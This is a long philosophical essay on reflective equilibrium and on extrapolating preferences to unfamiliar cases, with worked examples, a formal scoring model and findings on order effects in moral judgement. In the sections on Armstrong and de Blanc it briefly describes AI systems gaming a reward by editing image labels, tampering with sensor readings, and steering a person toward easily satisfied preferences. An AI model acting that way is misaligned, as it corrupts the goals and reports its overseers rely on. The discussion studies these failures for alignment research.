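Transitivity and independence are the same for everyone, but people also have principles of their own, such as "family comes first", which can conflict with their judgements about particular cases. Someone who believes that family comes first may also believe that she should feed a starving stranger before paying for her cousin's new kitchen. She can restrict the principle or change her mind about the kitchen. Reflective equilibrium is the state she reaches when she has adjusted her considered judgements, principles and background theories to each other so that they fit together. Philosophers also use the term for the method of reaching that state.

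### From inference to justice

Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what makes a rule of inference good. He answered that rules and inferences support each other. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change.

Suppose someone follows the rule that whatever has been true of every case so far will be true of the next. The rule works well for predicting whether a piece of copper will conduct electricity. But if the first three men she meets at a party are third sons, she won't expect the fourth to be one too, so she needs to restrict the rule. A gambler who expects red because black has come up five times in a row should give up his inference rather than change the rules of probability it breaks, because he relies on those rules everywhere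 else.

John Rawls applied the method to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgements, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and looked for principles that would account for them. He called these judgements "provisional fixed points". A theory of justice should fit them, but a strong enough argument could still overturn one.

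Rawls distinguished two versions of reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that match her existing judgements and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may change her mind completely. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, so in practice people compare a few.

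In 1979 Norman Daniels developed the wide version by giving a larger role to background theories, such as theories of psychology or of what morality is for. He required these theories to have some support apart from the judgements that the principles already fit. For example, if Nadia believes that relatives have a special claim on her only because she wants to help her brother, that belief gives her no extra reason to help him.

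### Learning what one values

Rawls and Daniels mainly wanted to justify principles of justice, but someone can follow the same steps to learn what she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that Rawls wrote in 1974 that the method is "a kind of psychology" and does not presuppose objective moral truths. The different aim affects which judgements she should start from and how she should treat a change of mind.

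For Rawls, a considered judgement comes from someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to reach the right decision. She should be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the result. The last condition makes sense for a judge, but less so for Nadia if she wants to know how much of her own money to spend on her family, because her attachment to them is part of what she is trying to understand.

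Rawls also discarded judgements made with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected in 1982 that this could defeat the purpose of describing a person's moral capacity. His objection is even stronger when the aim is to learn what someone values, since a hesitant judgement may be the first sign of something she cares about but hasn't thought through. It seems better to keep such judgements and record how confident she is in each.

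If there are moral truths, a complete change of mind may bring someone closer to them. But if she is trying to learn what she already values, the process may have replaced her values instead, which is Carlsmith's worry about idealised preferences. She can't rule this out, but she can write down where she started and why she made each change, so she can go back if a reason stops convincing her.

### Dividing $6,000

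The method has six steps: collect judgements, filter them, propose a principle, look for conflicts, revise one side, and repeat until nothing needs to change.

Suppose Nadia can give away $6,000 this year. Her brother owes $2,500 in rent and would also like $1,000 for a holiday. An uncle needs $1,000 for urgent dental treatment, and a cousin wants $1,500 towards a new kitchen. Together, these requests would use up all the money. She could instead give it to a charity that helps strangers abroad, where she thinks it would do more good than meeting any of these requests.

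She writes down her judgements before choosing a principle, because someone who already has a principle may judge cases to fit it. (The philosopher Alice Baderin has given a similar reason for testing political theories against the public's judgements instead of philosophers' own.) Nadia's list has five entries:

- She should pay the rent before giving to strangers, because otherwise her brother will lose his flat. She is very confident of this.
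- She should give a substantial amount to strangers every year. She is confident.
- A stranger's suffering matters as much as a relative's. She is confident.
- She should pay for her brother's holiday. She is only slightly more confident of this than not.
- She owes her family nothing.

She wrote the last entry after a quarrel with her mother and no longer believed it the next morning, so she crosses it out. She keeps the judgement about the holiday despite her doubts. Her revisions then go as follows:

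| Round | Principle | Conflict | Revision and reason | Family / strangers under this principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give each dollar where it does the most good | Her brother would lose his flat | She drops the principle, because she is surer about the rent | $0 / $6,000 |
| 2 | Help relatives before strangers | Strangers would get nothing | She limits the principle to urgent needs, because she sees no reason to put a kitchen before a stranger's life | $6,000 / $0 |
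| 3 | Meet relatives' urgent needs, then give where it does the most good | The holiday isn't urgent | She drops the judgement about the holiday, because she had made it only to please her mother | $3,500 / $2,500 |
| 4 | The same | Her reason for putting relatives first doesn't apply to her uncle | She replaces "relatives" with "people who rely on me", because reliance explains more of her judgements | $3,500 / $2,500 |
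| 5 | Meet the urgent needs of people who rely on me, then give where it does the most good | None that she can find | None | $2,500 / $3,500 |

She can drop the first principle and still keep the judgement that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a relative's, because she distinguishes how much someone's suffering matters from how far it is her job to relieve it.

In the third round she changes a judgement instead of the principle. She could extend the principle to cover holidays, but then she would have to pay for the kitchen too. She also asks herself whether she would still think she should pay if her mother never found out, and realises that she wouldn't. She may still buy her brother a holiday as a present.

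In the fourth round she considers background theories about why relatives should come first. Perhaps being related creates a duty, or people have a claim on her when they rely on her. She already thinks that an adopted child has the same claims as any other, and that she owes more to a colleague who has made plans around her promises than to one who hasn't. Reliance explains both judgements better than being related does. She would hold these judgements whatever she thought about her brother, so the reliance theory has the independent support that Daniels required.

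Nadia hasn't spoken to her uncle for 20 years, and he doesn't rely on her. When she sees that the theory gives him no special claim, she finds that she agrees. If she had still felt strongly that she should pay for his treatment, she would have had a reason to doubt the theory.

She can stop here for now, although next year's requests may bring a new conflict. At each step she had no formula for deciding whether to change the judgement or the principle. She considered how confident she was in each and what else she would have to give up.

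### A formula for equilibrium

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the whole process into rules that a computer can follow. Their model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and their negations, and a set of arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. The principles of her theory are a consistent set of sentences from the same list, and the theory's content is everything that follows from them.

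An achievement function scores each combination of commitments *C* and theory *T*, given her initial commitments *C*₀:

*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = α_A × *A*(*C*, *T*) + α_S × *S*(*T*) + α_F × *F*(*C* | *C*₀)

*A* is account, or how well the theory's content matches her commitments. *S* is systematicity, or how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles. *F* is faithfulness, or how many of her initial commitments she still holds. The weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

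Each measure equals 1 − *x*², where *x* measures how far she falls short:

- For account, *x* is a total penalty divided by the number of sentences, not counting negations. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence in its content that she has not accepted.
- For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle therefore scores 1.
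- For faithfulness, *x* is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or denied, divided by the number of sentences. New commitments cost nothing.

The computer finds the theory with the highest score given the current commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats these two steps. It breaks ties at random and stops when neither step changes anything. It always stops, because every change raises the score and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

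### A small calculation

Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on seven abstract sentences, which we can interpret as views about giving. Two of them are general. Family First holds that relatives' needs come before anything else Nadia could spend money on, and Most Good holds that money should go wherever it does the most good. The other five are about particular choices:

| Sentence | If Family First is true | If Most Good is true |
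|---|---|---|
| Tie: if the money would do equal good either way, help the relative | True | Left open |
| Rent: pay my brother's rent even if a charity could do more good with the money | True | False |
| Sofa: pay my brother's rent instead of buying a new sofa | True | True |
| Cousin: give to a charity that would do more good, even if a cousin needs the money | False | True |
| Charity: of two charities, choose the one that does more good | Left open | True |

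Suppose Nadia starts by accepting Most Good, Tie, Rent and Sofa. These conflict, because Most Good implies that Rent is false.

If her theory is Family First, it contradicts her commitment to Most Good, for a penalty of 1. Its content also includes Family First itself and the denial of Cousin, neither of which she has accepted yet, for a further 0.6. Account is therefore 1 − (1.6 / 7)² = 0.948. The theory has one principle and she has not changed any commitments, so the other two measures are both 1, and

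*Z* = 0.35 × 0.948 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.982

If her theory is Most Good, it contradicts Rent and doesn't imply Tie, for a penalty of 2. It also commits her to Cousin, Charity and the denial of Family First, for another 0.9. Account falls to 1 − (2.9 / 7)² = 0.828 and the total to 0.940. Family First scores higher, and no other theory does better.

Next she revises her commitments. If she accepts everything that follows from Family First, including the denial of Most Good, account rises to 1. She gives up one initial commitment, so faithfulness falls to 1 − (1 / 7)² = 0.980, and the total is 0.998. If she accepts the other consequences but keeps Most Good, account is 0.980, faithfulness is 1, and the total is 0.993. She therefore gives up Most Good, and no further change raises her score.

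This result depends on the weights. If we swap the weights for account and faithfulness, the two totals swap as well, and she keeps Most Good despite the contradiction.

Family First is also cruder than the principle Nadia reached by herself. The model can't generate "people who rely on me" because its list of sentences is fixed. It also treats her commitments as equally firm, although Beisbart and colleagues say that one could easily weight them differently. The model represents narrow reflective equilibrium, but one could add background theories to the assumptions behind its arguments.

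### Half a million simulations

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model on these seven sentences from 500 random sets of initial commitments. It ended at the highest possible score in 95% of cases. Three-quarters of those results were also "full" equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

These results came from a single small set of arguments. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested the model on 200 randomly generated sets, combined with different initial commitments, 36 choices of weights and four versions of the model, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. Two versions could revise all the commitments, or the whole theory, in one step. The other two could change the position on only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people reason.

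Freivogel and Cacean found that about three-quarters of the end points had the highest possible score in the versions that could revise everything at once, compared with between a third and a half in the one-sentence versions. The one-sentence versions often got stuck where no single change would help but a larger one would. This suggests that someone like Nadia should occasionally try a completely different principle instead of always patching the one she has.

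Full equilibria were rather rare overall. The method did better at removing contradictions. About 55% of the initial sets of commitments were consistent, compared with 74–77% of the highest-scoring results.

The less weight faithfulness was given, the further the highest-scoring results were from the initial commitments and from each other. In 58% of set-ups, more than one result tied for the highest score, so even the same person with the same weights could reach different results.

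The pattern is clearest in the versions that measure each shortfall by 1 − *x* instead of 1 − *x*². Freivogel and Cacean proved that if account has more weight than faithfulness in these versions, every highest-scoring result is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has more weight, every highest-scoring result keeps all the initial commitments, including any that contradict each other.

Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about how well the model performs, because the results depended so heavily on the set-up. Their lists had only six to nine sentences, not counting negations. A reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's philosophy paper *Turning the Trolley* needed 25 sentences, which allows about 850 billion possible sets of commitments. People's beliefs also don't resemble randomly generated arguments, so we can't infer from these percentages how often people would succeed.

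### Objections to the method

Critics such as Richard Brandt have argued that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. If Nadia starts from what she already thinks, she may only tidy up the opinions she grew up with. This is a fair criticism of the narrow version, but the wide version allows much larger changes. Michael DePaul describes someone who becomes convinced by Marx or Nietzsche and gives up many of her earlier beliefs. On Catherine Elgin's intermediate view, a person needs a reason to give up an initial judgement but may find one. In the formal model, the method's conservatism depends largely on the weight given to faithfulness.

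Some conservatism helps someone who wants to learn what she values. If Nadia ended up with none of her original judgements, she would learn little about what she had cared about at the start.

Brandt also objected that being confident of a judgement doesn't make it credible, so a person could reach a coherent set of false beliefs. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgement is that we ought to kill people at random. Defenders reply that she would have to reconcile this judgement with everything else she believes, and that any rule for excluding it in advance would depend on moral assumptions that also need testing. This is a good reply if the judgement is an isolated mistake, but not if her other beliefs support it.

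The objection is weaker when the aim is to learn what someone values, because an accurate account of a cruel person's values would include her cruelty. But that account would not give anyone else a reason to help her satisfy those values.

Judgements can depend on things the person considers irrelevant, which is a more serious problem for both aims. In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral questions affected professional philosophers' answers, and that neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect. Defenders of wide equilibrium reply that people can learn about such biases from psychology and correct for them. Nadia could do this by varying the order of the cases, as she could with the three jobs.

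Peter Singer would go further and discount judgements that come from evolved emotional reactions. For example, people object more to pushing someone off a bridge to save five others than to diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Singer argues that people react differently because our ancestors could kill by pushing but not by diverting trolleys, and that this difference has no moral importance. He may be right about what we ought to do. But Nadia's love for her brother probably has an evolutionary explanation too, and where a feeling came from doesn't settle whether someone values what it leads her to protect.

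Critics also point out that a person may be able to reach several equilibria. Suppose that, in the formal model, Nadia starts with Tie, Rent, Sofa, Cousin and Charity, and accepts neither general principle. Two results then share the highest score: Family First, which keeps Tie, Rent and Sofa, and Most Good, which keeps Sofa, Cousin and Charity. Chance determines which she reaches.

T. M. Scanlon suggests going back to where two such paths separated and asking whether the person made a worse decision on one of them. If she didn't, he thinks both results may be equally justified. Nadia's preference for paying the rent over buying a sofa would then be secure, since both results include it, but her judgements so far may not determine how to choose between her relatives and strangers.

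Others complain that the method is too vague to be useful. Singer calls the wide version "close to vacuous", because its defenders can respond to any criticism by adding it to the things a person should consider. Scanlon largely accepts this, but says that the method still rules out declaring one class of judgements justified in advance, or excluding a class of considered judgements from the process.

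The formal model shows that the method can be stated precisely, but someone still has to choose the weights. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the weights should be fixed by the method, depend on the topic, or be chosen by each person. If Nadia chooses them, her choice expresses a meta-preference about how to resolve her conflicts, which we would also need to elicit.

### A proposal for language models

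In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) proposes using the method to help align language models with human values. He compares it with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Brophy argues that this resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the model mostly adjusts its answers to fit the principles. He would let developers also revise principles that conflict with considered judgements or well-supported background theories. This could help them find badly written principles, much as Nadia found that "relatives" was too broad. However, they would still have to decide whose judgements to use, and people who start from different judgements may end up with different principles. Brophy acknowledges that a language model may not understand or care about moral claims as a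 person does, and he offers the method mainly as a guide for the people who design and assess the training.

### Why systematise at all?

In *Why Should Ethical Anti-Realists Do Ethics?* (2023), Carlsmith asks why someone who denies that there are moral facts should try to bring her judgements under general principles. If there are moral facts, at least one of two conflicting moral beliefs must be false. But someone who thinks there are none could do what seems best to her in each case. If a principle implies something she finds uncomfortable, it isn't clear why she should keep following it.

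This question is harder to dismiss in the example with two equilibria. Nadia's five initial judgements didn't contradict each other, but in the model she has to give up two of them so that a single principle can account for the rest. In the simulation that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the last change raises the score only from 0.991 to 0.992. On our interpretation, Nadia gives up the judgement that she should help a relative when her money would do equal good either way as part of that change.

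A scientist may ignore an odd measurement because she thinks that a simple law explains the others and that her instruments sometimes fail. If Nadia's judgements don't describe anything beyond her own values, a poor fit with a simple principle is much weaker evidence that one of them is a mistake, because people may care about many different things.

She still has reasons to look for principles. Conflicts between her judgements could cost her money, as the cycle in her job preferences could. This is a reason to resolve the conflicts, though not to reduce everything to one principle. A principle can also help her decide on requests unlike any she has had before, and explain to her cousin why she paid her brother's rent but not for the kitchen.

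Looking for a principle can also teach Nadia something even if she doesn't adopt it. She tried to state a rule, saw where it failed, and so learned why she had agreed to the holiday and that she cared more about reliance than about being related. François Schroeter describes a kind of reflection in which people make vague moral ideas more precise without trying to build a theory, and argues that even those who reject moral theories can reflect this way.

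When a principle conflicts with a firm judgement, someone using the method to learn what she values should probably ask what reason the principle gives her in that case. When Nadia looked for a reason to pay for the holiday, she found only her mother's approval, so she had good grounds to change her mind. But she can keep her judgement in favour of helping a relative in a tie if the only objection is that dropping it would shorten her list of principles.

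## Extending preferences to unfamiliar cases

Nadia used requests for a few thousand dollars to work out her principle about people who rely on her. Suppose the bank's charitable foundation now asks her to help it spend several million on eye operations. She has often compared projects that would save the sight of 1 to 10 people, but never one that would save the sight of 1,000.

If *n* is the number of people whose sight a project saves, two functions fit her judgements about the small projects equally well:

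*V*(*n*) = *n*

*W*(*n*) = 105(1 − e^(−*n*/100))

With *V*, every person adds the same amount of value. With *W*, each person adds slightly less than the one before, and the total never reaches 105.

| People helped | *V* | *W* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 66.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 105.0 |

The functions differ by less than 5% from 1 to 10 people, but at 1,000 *V* is more than nine times *W*. This could easily affect what the foundation does. Suppose it can either help 100 people for certain or take a 20% chance of helping 1,000. The gamble is better under *V*, with an expected value of 200 against 100 for the safe project, but worse under *W*, with 21 against 66.

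Nadia can't choose between the functions by thinking harder about small projects. She could ask herself how many people she would have to help for certain to do exactly as much good as an even chance of helping 10 people or nobody. The answer is 5 with *V* and about 4.9 with *W*, and nobody knows their own preferences that precisely. Even if she knew hers well enough to rule out *W*, some other function would follow *V* more closely up to 10 and still level off later.

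She could ask herself about the large project directly, but people are bad at imagining large numbers. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman's explanation is that people pictured one exhausted bird covered in oil, whatever the number. This is more believable than the literal reading, that 198,000 extra birds are worth $8.

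### Five ways to judge a new case

A project for 1,000 people is a larger version of something familiar, but other cases are new in kind. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how AI systems could learn human preferences, gives the example of whether a tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights if it suddenly turned up. Suppose explorers find 300 Neanderthals in a remote valley, and a mining company wants to move them out. Nadia wants to know what she thinks we owe them.

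She could find the most similar familiar case and copy her judgement about it. If the Neanderthals are like an isolated human tribe, the company should leave them alone. If they are more like chimpanzees, it might be enough to move them somewhere comfortable. Suppose she guesses at the similarities on a scale from 0 to 1. In emotional and family life, the Neanderthals score 0.9 for similarity to the human tribe and 0.5 for similarity to chimpanzees. In ability to take part in a legal system, they score 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, both comparisons average 0.6. If emotional and family life gets a weight of 0.7, the human tribe is the closer match, by 0.72 to 0.56. If legal ability gets that weight, chimpanzees are the closer match, by 0.64 to 0.48. This method works well when the new case differs only in some trivial way, but here she has to know which similarities matter before she can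 use it.

Or Nadia could apply a principle, such as "all human beings have human rights". Principles are quick to use, and they make it harder for the mining company to argue for a convenient exception. But biologists place Neanderthals in the human genus and usually in a different species from ours. Nadia adopted the principle when every living human belonged to one species, so she never had to decide whether "human" meant the genus or only our species.

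She could therefore ask why she thinks human beings have rights. It may be because they belong to her species, because they can suffer, or because they can plan their own lives. These usually go together in people, so she needs cases where they don't. She objects to cruelty to dogs, which can suffer but aren't human. She also thinks that adults should run their own affairs and that toddlers shouldn't, although both belong to her species. So she apparently cares about suffering when deciding whether to protect someone, and about the ability to plan when deciding whether to let them make their own choices. On this view the company must not hurt the Neanderthals, and whether it needs their consent depends on how well they can understand its proposal.

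Armstrong describes the same problem for an AI system in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The system gets a reward for pictures of smiling people, which all have the word "happy" written on them, while pictures of unsmiling people have the word "sad". These examples don't show whether the reward depends on the face or the word. If the system learns to edit the text, it can write "happy" under an unsmiling face. Armstrong wants the system to detect that the face and the word no longer match and to generate several possible interpretations of the reward. Someone still has to pick one, and a picture has hundreds of features that could matter.

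He also gives an example of people extending a value successfully. The people who wrote "all men are created equal" didn't have votes for women in mind, but he thinks the idea leads fairly directly to them. It does if the reasons for treating men as equals also apply to women.

Looking for the reasons behind Nadia's judgements can fail in two ways. Some reasons may always have supported the same choices in her experience, in which case her judgements about familiar cases can't show which reason she relied on. She may also invent a reason that played no part in her judgement, as people did in the experiments on choice blindness.

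She could also ask herself about the tribe directly and note her first reaction, before she has built an argument. Finally, she could avoid or postpone the choice. For example, the government could ban mining in the valley for ten years while linguists learn the tribe's language. But waiting is also a decision. If the tribe is shrinking by three people a year, it would lose a tenth of its members during those ten years, and a measles outbreak would force someone to decide at once whether to vaccinate people who can't yet give consent.

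Looking for reasons seems the best place to start, because Nadia needs them anyway to decide which similarities matter and what "human" should mean. Her direct reaction is then a useful check. Looking for reasons also helps with the eye operations. If she values the operations for what each patient gains, the thousandth patient gains as much as the first, which favours *V*. If she mostly values her own satisfaction in having helped, that satisfaction probably levels off, and *W* may describe her better.

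### One-step hypotheticals

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes a way to ask about new cases directly without changing the person much. He starts from the fact that people have few of their preferences in mind at any one time. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about her taste in music, though she could report it at once if asked.

A one-step hypothetical is a short question, or anything else that briefly draws someone's attention to an issue, such as an email or a television programme in the background. The person only needs to form a judgement, not say it aloud. The question should be the first of its kind in some short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier questions can't influence her. "Should a newly found Neanderthal tribe have human rights?" qualifies, unless it follows two hours of documentaries about the tribe. Armstrong calls this the first tentative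 step of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. It concerns what a person would think on meeting a new problem, with her intelligence and character unchanged.

The questions have to be short because a questioner can create preferences as well as find them. An AI system that had to satisfy Nadia's preferences would also have a reason to steer her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

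Nobody could carry out the whole procedure. At one question a week, 10,000 questions would take 192 years, and Nadia would change in the meantime. Armstrong therefore expects an AI system to estimate how she would have answered, so the result depends on how well it can predict her.

A reader asked Armstrong whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or merely force people to pick something, and he answered that they do a bit of both. He expects answers to new questions to depend on wording and timing more than answers to familiar ones do, but he doesn't expect them to be random. Suppose we could ask Nadia ten differently worded questions about the tribe, each as though it were the first. If she objects to the company's plan in nine of her answers, she probably has a preference that covers the case. If she supports giving the Neanderthals a vote in five and opposes it in the other five,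 she probably hasn't formed a preference about that.

The main weakness of the method is that a short question doesn't correct the person's ignorance. Nadia's first reaction to the word "Neanderthal" may come from cartoons about cavemen. Telling her what archaeologists know would correct this, but whoever chose the facts could use them to sway her. A reasonable compromise is to let her ask for facts and to record her answers before and after she receives them.

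Armstrong would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious. People have no experience of these, and their concepts may no longer apply. It isn't clear, for example, that a conscious plant would still be a plant as we understand the word. Some answers also rest on false predictions. People often imagine that achieving a goal would satisfy them for years, when the feeling would soon fade. Armstrong imposes the discount from outside, so it applies even if the person is completely confident.

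Remoteness alone is not a reason to discount someone's answer about a situation. Many people are surer that they would oppose slavery than of almost anything about their daily lives, although they will never have to vote on it. Armstrong similarly writes in *Models of preferences in distant situations* that a future with spaceships and the same morality as today is just "today's world - with lasers!" and raises no special difficulty, whereas a future with imperfect computer copies of people does, because we don't know whether our preferences about people apply to them.

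### When a concept breaks up

Armstrong uses "natural" as an example of a concept whose usual features can separate in unfamiliar cases. People who want natural products often assume that these products are healthy, traditional and less polluting. Someone could now make a food in a laboratory that was healthy and clean but not at all traditional, and it would be hard to say how far it satisfied a preference for natural food. He suggests extending the associated preferences instead, because "healthy" still has a fairly clear meaning for laboratory food.

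Suppose Nadia pays $2 extra for natural cheese and attributes $1.20 of that to health, $0.60 to lower pollution and $0.20 to tradition. A laboratory cheese that matches natural cheese on health and pollution should then be worth $1.80 extra to her. If she wouldn't pay anything extra for it, she has left out a reason, perhaps a general distrust of companies that redesign food. Armstrong notes that some people who reject genetic modification would accept selective breeding that produced the same plant, while others would not, depending on what drives their preference.

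Some concepts have one obvious successor. Physicists revised the concept of energy after Einstein, but Armstrong sees a definite continuity between the old version and the new. "Temperature" has at least two successors, the quantity that physicists define and the feeling of being hot or cold. "Human", as Nadia uses it when she talks about rights, seems more like "temperature".

Armstrong would rather avoid some of these situations. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, he discusses a race of conscious beings made to enjoy serving others. "Slave" and "willing" don't normally go together, so it is unclear what an objection to slavery implies here. If such beings already existed, freeing them against their will might do them no good. If they don't exist yet, we can decide not to create them and use machines without minds instead. He proposes an automatic penalty, which other preferences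 can outweigh, for any situation in which the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold. The penalty doesn't help with a tribe that explorers have already found, but it would count against a plan to clone Neanderthals.

A reader gave another argument for the penalty. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one she has overestimated. Suppose Nadia considers ten unfamiliar projects, each really worth 50, and each of her estimates is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is over 99.9%, so she will almost certainly choose a project that looks worth 70 over a familiar one worth 60. Subtracting 20 from her estimate for every unfamiliar project would prevent this, though she would sometimes miss an unfamiliar project that really was better.

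Another reader objected that the penalty favours whatever we have now. If we had grown up in a world of contented servants, the same rule would penalise freedom. Armstrong accepts this bias because he is trying to describe the values people actually have. He also grants that earlier assumptions about sexuality and gender no longer hold, and that people can reflect on such changes and decide they are fine with them. The penalty therefore makes most sense for choices that nobody can reverse, such as creating a new species, and is harder to justify for something people could try for a year and then abandon.

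### When the old picture of the world is wrong

Sometimes a person states a preference in terms of something that turns out not to exist. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Many of her goals came from beliefs she no longer holds, and she has to work out which goals to keep.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies this problem for artificial agents. Suppose programmers give an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain clearly defined atoms, which would leave its goal without a definite meaning. De Blanc rejects the option of defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings instead. The readings would stay meaningful whatever the agent learned, but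 they are only a proxy for what the programmers want, and the agent might tamper with them.

He proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one by working out which old states each new state corresponds to. Suppose an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

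De Blanc's method looks for two maps, one from each model to the other. A good pair of maps lets either model predict, as accurately as possible, what the other predicts about the results of moving and about what the agent will see. The method measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A computer starts with random maps and keeps making small improvements. The best of ten runs matched the five new positions to the old ones like this:

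| New position | Old position | Value if only the right end counts | Value if the old positions were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The value of each new position is the average value of the old positions it might correspond to. (The last column isn't in de Blanc's paper, but it follows from his map.) The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

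This works because the two models have similar structures, but the method ignores why the agent had its goal. Suppose the programmers chose the right-hand end only because a charging socket is three steps from the left-hand wall. The agent should then stop at position 4, one step short of the end. De Blanc grants that this answer is just about plausible, and we would need to know the programmers' reason to tell whether it is correct. He also describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

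### Can we trust reactions to strange cases?

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight to give reactions to invented cases. Frances Kamm relies on them heavily. In one of her cases, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on a giant turntable. Turning the table would carry them out of danger but kill a bystander. Kamm judges that turning it is permissible, and compares the case with many small variations to find out which features matter. She then looks for a principle that explains her judgements and an idea that makes sense of the principle. Invented cases let her change one feature and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible in real life.

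Joshua Greene argues that we should trust such reactions least when a case is most unfamiliar. He compares quick emotional judgements to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for ordinary photographs, and deliberate reasoning to its manual mode. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he says it would be a miracle if our automatic settings gave good answers to problems that nothing in our evolution, culture or personal experience had prepared us for. His view fits with Singer's doubts about evolved reactions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions* quotes a similar argument, in which the difference between close-up and remote harm is a "contingent, nonmoral feature of our evolutionary history".

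Selim Berker replied to such arguments in 2009 that brain scans and evolutionary history can't show which features are morally irrelevant. To conclude that physical closeness shouldn't matter, someone has to judge that it doesn't, and that judgement is itself an intuition. This is a strong reply, because deliberate reasoning also needs a starting point. If Nadia applies *V* to reach a verdict about 1,000 patients, she is extending a pattern from small projects just as much as if she had trusted her feelings.

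Experiments on order effects threaten Kamm's method more directly, because few people think that the order of two questions should affect the answers. Some philosophers initially replied with an "expertise defence", which Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann describe in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Most of the early experiments had tested people without philosophical training, and according to the defence, trained philosophers might do better. As Tobia et al. point out, the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to depend less on irrelevant factors than other people's do, not just to differ from them.

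Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order effects were about as large in philosophers as in other people. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they gave philosophers a better chance to avoid these effects. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two cases in which someone kills one person to save five from a runaway boxcar. In the "Switch" case, he diverts the boxcar onto a track where one person is standing. In the other case, he either pushes a hiker in front of the boxcar ("Push") or pulls a lever that drops someone through a trapdoor ("Drop"). Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

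The percentages who gave both actions the same rating were as follows:

| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, everyone | 24 | 45 |
| Drop and Switch, everyone | 46 | 70 |
| Either pair, professors specialising in ethics | 26 | 56 |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42 | 52 |

The ethics specialists seem to do worse than other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also told half of the participants to think carefully, consider other versions of each case and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases did no better.

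Wording had an even larger effect than order. In another part of the experiment, people chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800, or between similar programmes after a nuclear accident. Among philosophers who had not yet seen the other wording, 79% took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved.

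Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five biases and found moral philosophers less susceptible than other people to two of them. This supports the expertise defence only modestly, since the philosophers still showed some bias overall.

Reactions to strange cases may still be useful evidence despite these results. The average rating for Push hardly moved, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The rating for Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2, perhaps because people who had just condemned pushing felt they had to be consistent. Most people rated Push worse than Switch whichever came first. Someone who wants to learn what she values can therefore treat her reaction to Push as fairly stable evidence and her reaction to Switch as much weaker.

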